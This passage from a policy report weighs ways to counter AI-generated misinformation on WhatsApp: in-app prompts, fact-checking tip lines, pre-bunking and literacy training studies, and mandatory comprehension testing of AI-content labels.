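The app would still need something to trigger the prompt. It could show one for every forwarded video, which would annoy people, or only for videos with the double-arrow tag, which would miss a clip that she saved from TikTok. It could also read metadata on her phone, but this is usually gone by then. Apps already alert people in encrypted chats to other dangers. *Meta outlines updated scam alert system coming to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes alerts designed to protect users without outside oversight of their messages.

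If the check happens on the phone, a prompt reduces privacy only slightly. It delays each message by a few seconds, and people can still send whatever they want. Some people would still dislike being prompted to reconsider what they tell their own relatives.

### Tip lines

A tip line is a WhatsApp number that a fact-checking organisation runs and advertises so that people can forward messages they doubt. If the fact-checkers have already dealt with the claim, the sender gets an answer at once. Otherwise, the fact-checkers may investigate and reply later. The niece's uncle could use a tip line without knowing anything about watermarks, and a fact-checker could run the flood video through several companies' detectors for him.

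In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) studied tip lines that six Indian organisations ran during state elections. They analysed 580 text messages in English, Hindi and Telugu from 451 people.

| Outcome | Messages |
|---|---|
| False | 105 |
| Partly false | 33 |
| True | 58 |
| No verdict (out of scope, inconclusive or more information needed) | 384 |

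About two-thirds of the questions people sent got no verdict. Some messages weren't claims at all, such as "what is the capital of India". Of the 196 messages that did get a verdict, 70% were at least partly false, so people who asked about a checkable claim often had good reason to be suspicious.

Fact-checkers took 2.92 days on average to publish an answer, and finished about 94% within four days. That is fast for careful work, but if the flood video spread like the images in the 2019 simulation's data, it would probably have disappeared from most chats before the answer arrived. The answer could still help anyone who asked later. Shahi and Hale also cite research showing that much content reaches tip lines before it appears in large public groups. Tip lines could therefore give fact-checkers an early warning and supply the list of known fakes for phones to check against.

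Little is known about who uses tip lines. The researchers received only anonymous identifiers, with no information about age, education or income. A group of 59 regular users sent 189 of the 580 messages, about a third. Nobody in the data had sent claims to more than one organisation. Shahi and Hale cite interviews in which fact-checkers said they used WhatsApp partly to reach rural users, because it is simple and almost everyone has it, but these interviews don't show who actually writes to them.

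The study also left out pictures, audio and video, although only about 38% of tips were text. Synthetic videos may take longer to check than written claims, or less time if a watermark is still in the file.

Tip lines don't restrict anyone's speech, and messages stay private until someone chooses to share them. But the person who shares a message may be giving strangers a relative's words or family photographs. Tip lines also depend heavily on users' initiative, so they can't help someone who has no doubts about a video.

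### Training and corrections before exposure

People could also learn about a kind of fake before they see one. The IPIE's 2026 meta-analysis found that corrections given before exposure were the most consistently effective remedy for AI-made misinformation. In studies since 2020, these corrections made the misinformation seem less accurate by a small to moderate amount, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary.

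The content of the advance notice seems to matter a great deal. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a general warning about AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article. The warning did not identify which claim was wrong. Forecasters could be more specific before a hurricane, because some fakes are predictable. They could tell people to expect fake videos of ruined airports and of sharks in hotel pools, and say where to check whether the airport is open.

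A single lesson may not be enough to teach people to spot falsehoods of all kinds. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person training with 1,224 participants during India's 2019 elections. On average, the training did not significantly improve their ability to identify misinformation.

A much longer course in the Indian state of Bihar did better. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues tested a four-month school curriculum with 13,500 students in 583 villages, working with a state government agency. Students who took the course became better at telling true health information from false and relied less on unreliable sources. The effects lasted at least four months and extended to political misinformation, which suggests that students had learned a skill rather than a list of answers.

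Their parents improved too, although they hadn't taken the course. This matters especially in family chats, because a teenager who can explain a fake to her father may reach someone who would never use a tip line. Schoenberger's article on the study reports two remaining concerns: politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want such a course in schools, and someone still has to find a way to teach adults directly. The researchers plan a follow-up in Brazilian public schools to compare two ways of teaching the course.

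An experiment in South Africa reached adults directly on WhatsApp. The sample was 8,947 adult Facebook users, according to *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre on poverty. For six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent some of them three fact-checks every two weeks, either as a short text or as one of three versions of a podcast. Some recipients could earn small payments by answering quizzes about the fact-checks.

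Participants given the paid quizzes became better at telling true stories from false ones, even though the fact-checks had covered none of the stories in the test. They mostly became more sceptical of false stories, with no consistent change in their belief in true ones. EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview published by a network of governance researchers, reports that they were also less willing to share social media content. The short texts worked best, along with a podcast that acknowledged how fear for loved ones can lead people to believe rumours.

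The programme's effects were moderate, and it did not make people check claims more often or change how much news they got from social media. Many would also have ignored the fact-checks without the payments, so people who are sent a free bulletin may stop reading it after the first few issues.

Trusted organisations can also send accurate information before rumours spread. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) studied messages about COVID-19 sent to WhatsApp subscribers in Zimbabwe. In a survey of 864 people, the messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. They also seemed to reduce the share of people breaking lockdown rules by 30 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect for a few messages. The researchers measured rule-breaking with a list experiment, in which people say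 how many statements apply to them but not which ones. This makes it easier to admit to breaking rules but gives imprecise estimates, so the figure for knowledge is probably more reliable.

Short videos are cheaper than courses, but their effects are smaller. In a field experiment on YouTube, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed people clips about common manipulation techniques. The best result was a Cohen's h of 0.13, a measure of the gap between two proportions that here is roughly the difference between 50% and 56.5%. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how this would change sharing on Twitter, but had to assume that the effect would last a month and that sharing would fall in proportion to it. The YouTube experiment did not establish either.

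Teaching people to doubt fakes can also make them doubt genuine material. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoes of Doubt* that information about generative AI made news less believable. A course should therefore include genuine videos as well as fakes, and its organisers should test whether people still believe the genuine ones. Training takes participants' time but intrudes little on their privacy, although a WhatsApp service needs their phone numbers. The risk to free expression depends on who writes the lessons, since a government could use them to teach children to distrust its critics.

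### Requiring proof that labels work

Regulators could also try to make the labels themselves more reliable. Irfan argues that a label should not count as effective transparency unless independent tests show that people understand it. Irfan would treat labels like consumer safety disclosures and require platforms to publish the test results.

The tests would check whether people understand the label and whether it falsely reassures them, including by making them believe that a post must be harmless because somebody disclosed the AI use. They would also check accessibility, including whether screen readers can read the label and whether it makes sense without colour. Platforms would have to repeat the tests whenever they redesigned their feeds.

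Irfan compares rules that only require a label to exist to the rules on cookie banners, which were meant to give people a choice but mostly taught them to click "accept". None of the three measures shows what share of people notice the label in a feed, so regulators should add one that does.

Cost is an obvious objection. To estimate a comprehension rate of about 85% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly

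n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196 people

Testing one version of a label separately with general users, people with low literacy and people with impaired vision in the EU's 24 official languages would take about 14,000 interviews. At an assumed €20 each, the interviews would cost around €280,000. Meta could easily afford this, but a small video app might not. Regulators could let small companies use a label that someone else has tested, though people who notice a label in one app may miss it among the buttons of another.

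Writing the rules would also take time. Even the EU's voluntary code, which sets no pass mark, took about six months to go from first draft to final text. A binding standard would need agreement on which answers count as correct, how many people must give them, and what happens to a label that fails. By the time that was settled, AI tools might have changed enough to make the wording outdated.

The results could become outdated even sooner. Platforms constantly change their layouts and often show different versions to different users, so a label that passed in March could be behind a new button in April. Retesting after every change would be impractical. A rule could instead require a new test only when a change affects the label's wording, size, contrast or position, and regulators could make unannounced checks on the live app. Those checks would require recruiting people willing to let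 researchers observe how they use their feeds, which would reduce the participants' privacy.

A strict pass mark might also lead platforms to use larger labels or screens that interrupt every synthetic clip. These would make clips more tedious to watch, and honest creators, who already lose some trust by disclosing AI use, might lose more.
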